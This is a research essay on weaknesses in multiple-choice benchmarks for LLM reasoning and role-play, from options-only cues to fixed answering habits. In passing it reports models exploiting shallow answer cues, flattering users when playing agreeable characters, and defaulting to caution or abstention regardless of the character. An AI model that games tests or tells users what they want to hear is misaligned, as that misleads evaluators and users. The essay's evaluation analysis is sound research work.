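Later models write out their reasoning before they answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 0.557 on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the complete question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. Longer reasoning added little to accuracy.

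The researchers read 180 pieces of reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model about ARC options, and found five strategies. The models recalled facts about the options, eliminated options that were false in themselves, pointed out patterns, guessed the question, or used shallow cues, as when one model preferred 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list.

Shallow cues did not work very well. On ARC, reasoning that mentioned a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer compared with reasoning that mentioned none, although the researchers found no clear effect on MMLU. Guessing the question worked when the guess was good. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of the cases where the model chose the right answer and 9% of those where it did not.

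Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without the question is not always a flaw, because a model may have used the knowledge being tested. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding faults in benchmarks, gives an example in which the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because soda is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling and pick the can because it is recyclable, which requires roughly the knowledge that the original question tests.

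The argument is less convincing for role-play. A model that reconstructs a science question still has to know the science, which is what the question tests. A role-play item tests whether the model can adapt to a particular profile. A model that infers from three soothing replies that the cook must be blunt has shown some social understanding, but it hasn't adapted to a profile. It has worked out what the test writer was doing, and users of a role-playing model don't need it to do that.

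Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of how a model chose. Balepur and colleagues checked it in three ways. The models mostly gave the same answers with and without reasoning, and GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time. The researchers then altered the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct answer or inserting the word "banana", and the models always changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

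These checks make it less likely that the reasoning is unrelated to the answer. But a model could still pick an option because of its tone and then write a plausible justification, from which another model would also predict the right letter. A slight difference in politeness is harder to notice than a banana in a list of scientific purposes, and it might influence the choice without ever appearing in the reasoning.

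Changing the suspected cue is a more direct check. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine as the only one that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model picked the bottle as the odd one out. Here the choice followed the cue, but this is only one item, tested without the question.

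### When the options get in the way

Answer options can also mislead a model that would do better without them. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models on tests of theory of mind. One of these, Hi-ToM, uses puzzles about belief rather than role-play. In each puzzle, people move an object around and leave the room at different times. Some questions ask where the object really is, and others ask where one person thinks another thinks it is, with up to four levels of nested belief.

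The published Hi-ToM items have 15 options, each naming a container. The answer always appears in the story, so Gong and colleagues could remove the options and still mark the replies easily.

| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.549 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.481 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3-8B (no reasoning) | 0.557 | 0.510 |

Removing the answer options raised the accuracy of both reasoning models by about 14 points and lowered that of the model that answered directly by nearly five. Gong and colleagues conclude that reasoning models match their thoughts to the options instead of deducing the answer. In the reasoning they examined, a model given options jumped between them looking for a justification, but followed the story in order without them.

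The reasoning models may also have reached the output limit before answering, perhaps because the list of 15 containers made them reason for longer. Gong and colleagues generally limited output to 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were most common at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They kept the options but interrupted the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Its score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, more than it gained from removing the options. The options may have lowered scores mainly by prolonging the reasoning, and repeating the test with a much higher limit would show whether they do any other harm.

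Gong and colleagues also had models reason without the options and then choose from the list. This helped on Hi-ToM but not on two tests with more open questions. In one item, about why a girl smiles at her friend, a model reasoned that she might be agreeing to go to the park, which was not among the options. The cook item is open in the same way. A model might produce several good replies to the sailor, none of them listed, so it needs the options to determine which distinctions matter.

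### Whether a model uses an available cue

Success on an options-only test shows that the options contain a cue to the answer, but not that the model relies on that cue when it can read the whole item. Similarly, a student who could guess half the answers in an exam from the wording of the options may still read the questions and work out the answers.

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues suggest judging common sense by how much more accurate a model is with the question than without it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, object that subtraction can't isolate what a model achieves without shortcuts. On HellaSwag, for example, Gopher got 79.1% right with the question and 57.0% without it, so it needed the question for at least 22.1% of the items. On the items it got right both ways, it may have used the question, cues in the answer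 choices, or both. The share it answered using the question could therefore be anywhere from 22.1% to 79.1%, and subtraction gives only the lowest possible figure.

To build a better test, Balepur and Rudinger searched six commonsense benchmarks, including Social IQa, for pairs of questions in which the correct answer to each was also a wrong option for the other. They then gave both questions the same two options. For instance, if the answer to one question is "the sun" and the answer to the other is "the rain", a model that ignores the questions and always prefers "the sun" gets exactly one right. This produced 820 questions on which a preference based only on the options can't beat 50%.

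If some models owed their high rank to such preferences, they should have dropped down the ranking on the new set. They did not. Balepur and Rudinger compared the rankings of 12 models, all released before 2025, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones:

> tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so if there were no ties, only four pairs changed order where tau was 0.88, since (62 − 4)/66 = 0.88, and only three where it was 0.91.

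This is good evidence that options-only cues did not determine which models ranked highest, but the models may still have used them. If every model gained ten points from the cues, all the scores would be too high and the ranking would stay the same. The new questions also had only two options, while some of the originals had as many as eight, which gives a model more to compare. The new questions were also about general commonsense, with no character to play.

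The closest equivalent in role-play is an experiment with HEART-Bench, whose distractors are other characters' replies to the same situation. On 176 items, Peng and colleagues kept the situation and options the same and changed only the memories that the model could read. The 16 models averaged:

- 42.6% with the right character's memories, chosen to suit the situation;
- 36.7% with the right character's memories, chosen at random;
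- 23.5% with another character's memories, chosen to suit the situation.

The options never changed, so a model that relied only on their wording would have scored the same each time. The models' choices clearly depended on whose memories they read. Because a Gemini model wrote the first drafts of 497 of the 673 keys, Peng and colleagues also checked whether models recognised their own company's writing. Without memories, Gemini models scored 25.8% on those items and the other models scored 25.9%, so the Gemini models apparently did not recognise it.

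Such good results may not carry over to benchmarks with more obvious cues. To find out whether a model relies on a particular cue, researchers would have to show it the whole item and vary the cue and the profile independently. Suppose the cook item has one blunt reply and one gentle reply, and exists in four versions:

| Profile | Longer reply | Choice of a model that follows the profile | Choice of a model that follows length |
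|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Blunt | Blunt | Blunt |
| Blunt | Gentle | Blunt | Gentle |
| Gentle | Blunt | Gentle | Blunt |
| Gentle | Gentle | Gentle | Gentle |

A model that follows the profile gets all four right, and one that chooses by length gets two. Most models would probably fall in between. If, across many such items, a model is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is longer and 70% of the time when the wrong answer is longer, the 20-point difference measures how much length affects its choices when it can see the full profile.

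People would need to confirm that the extra words don't change which reply suits the character, since talking at length makes a blunt cook seem less blunt. Each cue also needs its own set of versions, because a model that isn't influenced by length might still reject every reply with an exclamation mark.

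## Fixed answering habits mistaken for skill

A model can score well without reading the profile or using cues in the wording if it has a habit that happens to match the answer key. A habit here is one rule that the model applies to every item, such as saying "no", declining to answer or choosing the kindest reply. The habit scores 100% if the key follows the same rule throughout the benchmark, but a model that understands every character can score zero because of its habit if the key follows the opposite rule.

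The easiest way to check for fixed answering habits is to calculate a constant-answer baseline, the score of a program that gives the same answer to every item. This baseline equals the share of items for which that answer is correct, so RPEval's yes/no scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of its correct answers are "yes".

### CHARM

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models keep to what their character could know. A model playing Shakespeare, for instance, should not be able to explain smartphones. The benchmark has 40 real and fictional characters, eight from each of five regions: the United States and United Kingdom (counted as one region), Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are historical, such as Confucius and Don Quixote, and half are contemporary, such as the footballer Son Heung-min.

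In the main test, models play only the historical characters. Temporal questions cover 30 modern concepts. Cross-universe questions are about a contemporary person or fictional character from the same region, whom the historical character could not have heard of.

The test has two stages, which the model completes in separate runs:

- In the awareness stage, the model answers 680 direct questions with "yes" or "no". Shakespeare might have to say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the drama *The Queen's Gambit*. The correct answer is always "no".
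- In the compliance stage, the model answers 1,332 questions with five options. One question is who taught Beth Harmon to play chess. The options are the president of the local chess club, the custodian at her orphanage, the librarian there, a famous author of chess books, and "I cannot answer that question". The correct answer is always the last of these, which is to abstain.

Han and colleagues then pair the results from the two stages. The compliance gap is the share of cases in which the model recognised the limit in the first stage but did not abstain in the second. A recognition failure is a case in which the model neither recognised the limit nor abstained.

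| Model | Compliance gap | Recognition failure | Recognised the limit | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 8.9% | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0% | 10.5% | 94.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.3% | 4.5% | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 21.5% | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 33.6% | 2.0% | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7% | 15.8% | 62.6% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024. For all six models, the compliance gap is larger than the recognition failure rate. Han and colleagues conclude that models can usually identify where the character's knowledge ends but fail to keep their answers within that limit.

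The overall figures hide a large difference between the two kinds of question. GPT-5.5's compliance gap was 4.5% on temporal questions and 87.8% on cross-universe questions. Its totals imply that it abstained on at least 85% of the temporal questions and at most about 12% of the cross-universe questions, so it did not apply one answering habit to the whole test.

The wording may be part of the reason. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is addressed to Shakespeare, whereas the question about Harmon could come from any quiz. The prompt also instructs the model to "select the correct answer" and to choose the answer that the character would most likely give. These instructions conflict for the Harmon question, and a model that follows the first will pick the custodian.

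### What a program that always abstains would score

A program that always said "no" in the awareness stage and always chose the abstention option in the compliance stage would score 100% in both, with a compliance gap of zero. It would also be useless for role-play, because when playing Shakespeare it would deny knowing what a sonnet is and decline to say who wrote *Hamlet*.

The high awareness scores are therefore weak evidence that models understand the characters' limits. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, scored highest of the six. It may know what Shakespeare could not have known, or it may just tend to answer "no" to questions of this kind. Including some questions whose correct answer is "yes" would help distinguish between these explanations.

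Low compliance scores are also ambiguous, because a model may avoid the abstention option whichever character it plays. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found such a tendency outside role-play. Models used a search tool to answer questions, some of which had no answer in the material. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on only 1.4% of the unanswerable questions, and 3.2% when the tool refused to return a result. A direct instruction in the prompt raised the rate to 17.3%. Neither model was tested on CHARM, but a general tendency not to abstain could account for part of the gap on CHARM.

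Han and colleagues also ran the two stages in a single conversation, using GPT-4o and the cross-universe questions. For example, the model first said that Shakespeare did not know Harmon, then had to answer the question about her chess teacher. Its abstention rate rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. Han and colleagues do not count this as better compliance, since the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous answer. But the result shows that GPT-4o would choose the abstention option on most of these questions under some conditions, so the original 10.4% is a poor estimate of what it can do.

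### The override check

To find out why models failed to abstain, Han and colleagues wrote 736 verification questions, in which the model plays the contemporary character. As Beth Harmon, it has to say who taught her chess, and the correct answer is now the custodian. The researchers call a case an override if the model does three things:

1. as Shakespeare, it says that it does not know Harmon;
2. as Shakespeare, it nevertheless picks the custodian;
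3. as Harmon, it also picks the custodian.

> Override rate = cases that meet all three conditions / cases that meet the first two

The rate was between 78% and 100% for five of the models and 50.5% for Qwen3-8B. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the models know the fact and fail to suppress it while playing a character who doesn't know it.

That explanation fits GPT-5.5, which picked the true answer in 519 of its 643 cross-universe gap cases, but not GPT-4o, which picked it in only 60 of about 571. In the other 511 or so, GPT-4o chose something false, such as the president of the chess club. If the true answer was always among the options, as in the Harmon question, choosing at random among the four answers would have hit it about 143 times. GPT-4o picked it less than half as often. It may have been suppressing the fact and then guessing wrongly instead of abstaining, much as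 a person who had never heard of Harmon might do in a quiz.

The compliance gap also varied by region. It averaged 58.5% for characters from Spain, 50.2% for the English-speaking countries, 48.6% for China, 39.7% for Indonesia and 38.9% for South Korea. The override rate was highest for the English-speaking countries (88.9%) and lowest for South Korea (62.7%). Han and colleagues suggest that models have more information about well-documented Western characters, and so more to suppress. If so, a model can appear more compliant for Korean characters simply because it has less information about them.

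The pattern is not very firm, because the models differ a lot. GPT-5.5 had its smallest gap for the English-speaking countries, and Qwen3-8B had its largest for South Korea. Han and colleagues describe the regional results as broad tendencies.

The verification questions only partly guard against a fixed habit. A program that always abstained would get all of them wrong, but its compliance score would still be 100% because that score does not include them. They affect only the override rate, and only where the model has already picked the true answer while playing Shakespeare. The program would have no such cases, so its override rate would be undefined (0/0).

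A further control put the cross-universe questions to the models without a role. The published percentages are consistent with the same small set of cases (GPT-4o's 93.3% is 56 out of 60), so this control confirms that models usually know the facts they have already given. Neither control tests models playing Shakespeare on a question that he should be able to answer.

CHARM already contains most of the material needed for a better scoring method. The Harmon question has two versions with the same options, and abstaining is right for Shakespeare but wrong for Harmon. If a model had to answer both versions correctly to earn a point, a program that always abstained or always gave the true answer would score zero.

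### Rewarding answers as well as refusals

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, built a test of characters' knowledge that includes both kinds of item. It has 4,386 questions from eight novels, each with four possible answers and a refusal. In 2,442 of them the character could know the fact, so the fact is the key. In the other 1,944 the key is the refusal. The score is a harmonic mean weighted by the number of questions:

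> Score = (2,442 + 1,944) / (2,442/answer accuracy + 1,944/refusal accuracy)

The score is zero if either accuracy is zero, so a program that always refused would score zero even though it would be right on 44% of all the questions.

One system they tested, a version of their own character memory system with the store of facts removed, came close to doing this. It correctly refused 93.1% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 10.8% of the answerable ones, for a combined score of 17.8%. On a test like CHARM's compliance stage, the same behaviour would look excellent. HippoRAG, an existing system that retrieves passages from the whole book, tended to do the opposite. It correctly answered 65.4% of the answerable questions but refused only 11.3% of the others, for a combined score of 20.9%.

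Another method is to report two figures for refusals, as *Stick to What You Know* (2026) does for factual questions outside role-play. The first is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses, and the second is the share of the model's refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. Half of the paper's questions are answerable, so a model that refuses every question scores 100% on the first figure but only 50% on the second.

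### RoleConflictBench

A fixed answering habit can also be a preference for certain kinds of people. *ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models respond to the situation or follow a fixed ranking of social roles. Each item is a short story whose narrator has two roles with competing demands and wants to know which to put first. The model advises the narrator rather than playing a character, but a fixed preference would have the same effect in role-play.

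The researchers chose 65 roles, such as father, judge, neighbour and nun. GPT-4.1 wrote three duties for each role and three situations for each duty. Each situation has an urgency of 1 (routine), 2 (important but able to wait) or 3 (critical). The researchers then formed 1,546 pairs of roles from different areas of life, such as family and work. Combining the three levels of urgency for one role with the three for the other gives nine stories per pair, or 13,914 in total.

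The expected choice is the role with the more urgent duty. In one story, a man who is both a father and a judge learns that his son has stolen from a shop, while he also has a file to read for a simple hearing in two weeks, so his duty as a father should come first. In another, he has promised his child a games console but must sign the order that releases a defendant from custody, so his duty as a judge should come first.

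The design deals well with fixed preferences. For every pair of roles, the first is more urgent in three stories, the second is more urgent in three, and both are equally urgent in three. A model that always puts judges before fathers is therefore right in exactly half of the stories with unequal urgency. The score Shin and colleagues calculate from the answers is harder to interpret.

### How the score works

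For each pair, the researchers take one of the roles and calculate how often the model chooses it when it is more urgent (p_high), equally urgent (p_equal) and less urgent (p_low). A model that follows urgency perfectly should have values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The score adds up the squared distances from these values, averaged over all pairs, and lower is better:

> S = 100 × average of [(p_high − 1)² + (p_equal − 0.5)² + (p_low − 0)²]

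A perfect policy scores 0. A random policy chooses each role half the time, so all three values are 0.5 and the score is 100 × (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) = 50. A policy with a fixed ranking always chooses its preferred role, so all three values are 1 and the score is 100 × (0 + 0.25 + 1) = 125. If it prefers the other role, all three values are 0 and the score is still 100 × (1 + 0.25 + 0) = 125.

The ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 72.06 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 85.63 (OLMo2-32B-Base). Random choice scores 50, so Shin and colleagues conclude that the models were worse than random at responding to urgency.

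That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a model follows urgency for 60% of the pairs and a fixed ranking for the other 40%, and also uses its ranking to settle ties. In the first group, it loses points only on ties and scores 25. In the second, it scores 125. The total is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 125 = 65, which is worse than the random score. But when urgency is unequal, the model is right in all the stories in the first group and half of those in the second, or 80% overall, compared with 50% for random choice.

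The score has this effect because it squares the errors. A model that is always wrong about some pairs and always right about others scores worse than one that is right half the time on every pair. The first model also loses points for choosing consistently in stories where the urgency is equal, although no choice is wrong in those stories.

The figure of 50 for random choice is also too low for this test. It would be correct if a random policy chose each role exactly half the time, but there are only three stories for each level of relative urgency, and each model answered each story once. The share of stories in which a model chooses a given role can therefore only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 at each level. For a random policy, this adds a variance of 0.25/3, or about 0.083, to each of the three terms, which raises the expected score by 25 points. Random choice would therefore score about 75 on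 average, roughly the same as GPT-4.1's 73.26. For the same reason, no model can score 0.

| Policy | Score | Right when urgency is unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Follows urgency, settles ties by a ranking | 25 | 100% |
| Random choice, in theory | 50 | 50% |
| Follows urgency for 60% of pairs, a ranking for the rest | 65 | 80% |
| Follows urgency for half the pairs, a ranking for the rest | 75 | 75% |
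| Random choice, one answer per story | about 75 | 50% |
| Fixed ranking | 125 | 50% |

A score of 75 could therefore come from coin flips or from a model that is right three-quarters of the time. If all ten models mixed urgency with a ranking in this way, their scores would mean they were right in about 70% to 76% of the unequal stories. They may well have done worse, but we can't tell from the score alone. The share of unequal stories each model got right would be a much clearer measure.

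Shin and colleagues have better evidence for their other claim, that models have fixed preferences. They plotted how often GPT-4.1 chose each role at each level of relative urgency. It chose a role somewhat more often when that role was more urgent, but it mostly chose the roles near the top of its ranking even when they were the less urgent ones. Irrelevant information also changed its advice. For the same stories, its preference score for family roles, out of a total of 100 across all areas of life, was 16.3 by default, 26.7 when the user was a man and 18.6 when the user was a woman.

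Some of the expected answers are doubtful too, because GPT-4.1 added details when it turned short descriptions of situations into stories, and these can change which situation is more urgent. Three annotators compared the urgency of 300 pairs of situations, and their majority agreed with the labels 98% of the time, but they judged the descriptions rather than the finished stories. In one pair, a delivery driver's parcel is slightly late (urgency 1), while as a citizen he wants to watch an online election forum (urgency 2). The story adds that the parcel contains medication that a customer expects before nightfall. Most people would probably deliver it first, but the expected choice is the forum.

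Shin and colleagues acknowledge that urgency is not the only good reason for a choice, and that some cultures might put a duty to parents ahead of a more urgent duty. They describe a perfect score as a reference point, not as ideal conduct.

### The habit of choosing the kindest reply

In tests with characters, the most worrying habit is choosing the kindest or most moral reply. This habit would not be surprising, since developers train most models to be helpful and harmless, and it may have contributed to models' lower scores for negative characters in SocialBench.

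*RoleCDE* measured the habit with 23,871 dilemmas, each offering one option that follows the role's values and one that follows ordinary morality. For example, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor violation that would delay an urgent shipment. Of 17 models, 12 chose the role's option less than half the time. The rates ranged from 12.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 58.5% for GPT-4.1.

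The role's values oppose morality in every dilemma, so a program that always picked the less moral option would appear perfectly faithful to its role. This makes the researchers' proposed remedy hard to judge. They trained two small models on responses that followed the role, and the models then chose the role's option more often. The models may have learned to weigh a character's values, or just to pick the less moral option. Dilemmas in which the role's values and morality favour the same choice would help to show which.

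Models also do worse with bad characters when they write their own lines. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model scored how well the lines fitted the character. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed people and egoists, which suggests that selfishness causes much of the difficulty and outright malice adds little.

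These low scores did not always result from kindness. In one scene where two scheming villains were supposed to manipulate each other, Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats, which doesn't suit such calculating characters. In a multiple-choice test, a model with this weakness might show a different fixed habit, picking the most aggressive reply for every villain.

The villains may have been harder to play for some other reason, such as more complicated plots. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, addressed this by rewriting profiles to give the same character the opposite morality. On CoSER, a test in which characters talk to each other over several turns, Qwen3-235B's score fell by 22.17 points when good characters became bad and rose by 3.47 when bad characters became good. DeepSeek-v3.2's score fell by 19.89 and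 rose by 1.79 under the same changes.

The direction of these changes is good evidence that morality matters, but their sizes differ widely. One explanation is that rewriting a profile also makes the character harder to play, perhaps because the new traits don't fit the rest of the person's life. Let m be the effect of morality and c the drop caused by rewriting, and assume that both are the same in each direction. For Qwen3-235B, m + c = 22.17 and m − c = 3.47, so m is about 12.8 points and c about 9.4. On this estimate, rewriting accounts for more than 40% of the large fall.

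Jun and colleagues also compared a model before and after preference training, in which developers train a model on people's choices between two responses. The gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 to 7.63 points. Fidelity to immoral characters fell by almost half, from 13.44 to 7.01, while fidelity to moral ones rose slightly. This supports the view that training for agreeable behaviour contributes to the problem.

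### How often the profile changes the choice

In the most informative recent experiment, *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2026 play the characters in 40 stories, each starting from the middle of the plot. At every important decision, they also recorded what the model did when the character's personality was removed from the prompt, leaving only the name, location and memories. A judge model rated each action on a five-step scale, from giving way to using force, threats, theft or deception, and decided which steps would suit the character.

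With the full profile, the models' actions suited the character 80% to 86% of the time. Without the personality, they still suited it 72% to 81% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 83% with the personality and 81% without it, so the personality in the profile contributed very little to its apparently good role-play. Across the models, the profile both changed the type of action and produced a suitable one in only 7% to 18% of decisions.

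One character, Isolde, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. In interviews during the story, the model described her traits well enough to score the full 100 points. But when her personality called for force, it chose a more cautious action, and it made the same choice with the personality removed. A model can evidently describe a character correctly and still choose actions out of habit.

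The models lean towards caution, but they can still play unpleasant characters. When the profile called for crossing a line, five of the six models did so 79% to 87% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 64% of the time. The default action was weaker than the profile called for in about one decision in six and stronger in about one in ten.

Questionnaires and tests of flattery also show that models adjust their answers to the character they play. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 gave answers low in care and fairness when they played toxic characters, such as a gossip columnist who enjoys humiliating people. Shah and Mishra tested 13 small open models in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026). In nine of them, more agreeable characters were significantly more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Because niceness depended on the character,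 it can't have come only from a fixed habit.

### Matched items

The best protection against fixed habits is to use matched items, which keep the situation and the replies and change only the character, much as HEART-Bench does. A reply that is right for one character is then wrong for another. The table shows how three imaginary models would do if the four replies to the frightened sailor served four members of the crew:

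| Character | Key | Always picks the kindest reply | Always picks the bluntest reply | Reads the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt cook | A | B | A | A |
| Kindly surgeon | B | B | A | B |
| Strict boatswain | C | B | A | C |
| Cabin boy who wants everyone to be happy | D | B | A | D |
| Score | | 25% | 25% | 100% |

Any rule that ignores the profile scores 25% on average, because each reply is the correct answer exactly once. This holds for habits that nobody has thought of, as well as for cues such as length.

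Matched items can also measure how often a model relies on a habit. Suppose a model reads the profile in 60% of items and picks the kindest reply in the rest. It gets the surgeon right every time, because the kindest reply is correct there, and the other three right 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. The average looks like moderate skill, but the 40-point gap between the surgeon and the others is the share of items in which the model picks the kindest reply without reading the profile.

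A stricter method gives credit only if the model answers correctly for every character in the set. A model that relies on a fixed habit then scores zero, but one that makes occasional random mistakes also loses a lot of points, as with rotated options.

A role-play test needs some characters who differ from the model's default. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) found that models could easily play a strong maths student, largely because they already answered like one. Playing a weak student was harder, and some older models, such as GPT-4-turbo, changed little. A test with only strong students would have credited them with role-play they had not done.

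Matched profiles also need to be written with equal care. If a writer invents the blunt cook first and then changes a few words to make him kind, the second profile may be less coherent, as the unequal results of Jun and colleagues suggest. Writing each character from scratch avoids this, but the profiles may then differ in length or detail. Alternatively, the writer can rewrite both profiles, so that any loss of quality from rewriting affects them equally.

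A model can still pass by matching words. If the profile calls the cook "blunt" and only one reply is blunt, the model needs to know little more than what the word means. HEART-Bench makes this harder by replacing the list of traits with memories. A test writer could also keep the character and vary the situation. The same cook might speak gently to a dying shipmate, and a model that always picks the bluntest reply for blunt characters would get that item wrong.

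## Whether choosing a good reply predicts giving one

A multiple-choice test gives the model four replies to choose from. In real role-play, the model has to write its own reply and then respond to whatever the other person says next. A multiple-choice score is therefore evidence about role-play only if models that recognise good replies also tend to produce them, and to behave well over a whole conversation.

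### Why one ability need not bring the others

When a model sees the cook's reply "Yes. He'll shout, and then he'll eat biscuit. Scrub the pot" in a list, someone else has already thought of the biscuit, kept the sentences short and left out any comfort. The model only has to pick it out as a better fit for the cook than the other three replies. Without the list, the same model might write a paragraph of sympathy, because its developers trained it to be considerate. Conversely, a model that could write an excellent reply that isn't among the options may have to choose between lines it would never have used.

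Results from earlier sections show signs of such gaps. CoSER-Llama-3.1-8B is almost 20 points behind Qwen3-8B on SocialBench but nearly level with it when both write their own replies. In CHARM, models playing Shakespeare often denied knowing a person and then answered a question about her. Removing the options from theory-of-mind puzzles raised two models' scores and lowered a third's.

A model can use its ability to recognize good replies to improve its own, but only if it can choose among drafts before replying. Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are good. If it writes four independent drafts, the probability that at least one is good is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If it then picks a good draft 90% of the time when there is one, it gives a good reply about 68% of the time. A model that sends its first draft gives a good reply only 30% of the time, even if it would score just as well on a multiple-choice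 test.

In a conversation, a model has to do more than give good individual replies. It also has to notice problems that nobody points out, remember what it has said and recover from its mistakes. The chance of at least one bad reply also grows with the length of the conversation. If each reply has a 95% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, a conversation with ten replies has only about a 60% chance of containing no bad ones.

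### SocialEval: choosing and writing in the same scenes

*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories in Chinese, GPT-4o translated them into English, and professional translators checked the translation. The model plays the protagonist, who has a social goal such as escaping a bully. At each turning point it chooses between about two lines, each leading to a different continuation. On average, a story has 9.46 endings, and the protagonist reaches the goal in 1.41 of them.

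The same stories include 2,493 ordinary items that ask which line shows a particular interpersonal ability. On these, the best models nearly matched people. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.6%, against an average of 80.2% for graduate students. But it reached the protagonist's goal in only 47.1% of the stories, compared with 61.8% for the students. Neither task required writing, so choosing well on single items did not guarantee choosing well through a whole story.

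Part of the larger gap may come from errors compounding across choices. With an average of 2.17 lines to choose from at each turning point, a story with nine or ten endings takes about three choices to finish, since 2.17³ is about 10. A player who chooses correctly 78% of the time then reaches the goal in 0.78³, or 47%, of the stories, and one who chooses correctly 85% of the time does so in 61%. A difference of seven points per choice becomes 14 points by the end. This is a rough estimate, because some stories have more than one good ending. Models were also more likely than people to choose friendly lines even when doing so kept them from reaching the goal.

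In a smaller experiment, Chen, Zhou and colleagues had five models write the protagonist's next line at these turning points, 100 times in each language. Annotators judged whether the line meant the same as one of the available options. The researchers then checked whether the model had chosen that option when shown the list. The table gives the English results, and the last column multiplies the two before it.

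| Model | Wrote a line like one of the options | Chose that option, if so | Wrote and chose the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 72% | 85% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 85% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66% | 82% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 74% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 43% | 72% | 31% |

The researchers conclude that multiple-choice questions can effectively reflect what models would write. The third column supports this conclusion, although with about two options a random choice would match nearly half the time. The last column supports it less. It averages 48% in English and 54% in Chinese, so in about half the cases the test did not record the line the model would have written, usually because the screenwriters had not thought of it.

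This experiment used the same models and the same situations in both formats, which is rare. But it compared only the meaning of the replies. It could not show whether the written lines would succeed, because the stories have no continuation for a line that isn't on the list and the annotators did not rate the quality of the written lines. Matching by meaning also ignores tone. A gentle paragraph explaining that the captain will probably shout means much the same as the cook's blunt answer, but would be poor role-play.

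### SocialCC: knowing a custom and acting on it

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests how models behave in conversation. Its 3,060 scenarios, written by hand and covering 60 countries, have characters from different countries try to agree on something such as a gift or a meeting date. The full results cover 14 models, though the abstract mentions eight. Nejadgholi and colleagues, who argue that single replies can't measure cultural competence, consider *SocialCC* an important step towards testing it.

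Two models talk to each other. One knows the relevant custom and tries to lead the other into breaking it. The model under test knows only its character, the scene and its goal. The conversation has three steps:

1. The first model suggests something unsuitable. The tested model earns a point for awareness if it objects without a prompt.
2. If the tested model agrees, the first model asks whether the suggestion might be inappropriate. The tested model earns a point for knowledge if it names the custom.
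3. The first model says something that conflicts with a value widely held in the country. The tested model gets a point if it identifies the value, and up to three points for its behaviour.

In one conversation, GPT-4o plays Kim, a Japanese student choosing a gift for another Japanese student, Emily. His friend Mike suggests lilies. Kim agrees that they are beautiful and proposes adding a card. When Mike asks whether lilies are a good choice for someone from Japan, Kim replies that they can be associated with funerals and suggests cherry blossoms or a bonsai tree. GPT-4o had the knowledge but did not use it until Mike hinted at the problem.

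Across all scenarios, GPT-4o named the custom 60.7% of the time and objected unprompted 44.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that there is a significant gap between what models know and what they apply. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, but five of the 14 models objected more often than they named the custom. GPT-4.1 objected in 69.2% of the conversations and named the custom in 58.1%. A model can object without knowing the exact custom. Llama-3-70B, for instance, avoided chrysanthemums as a gift for a Dutch character because it associated them with death in China.

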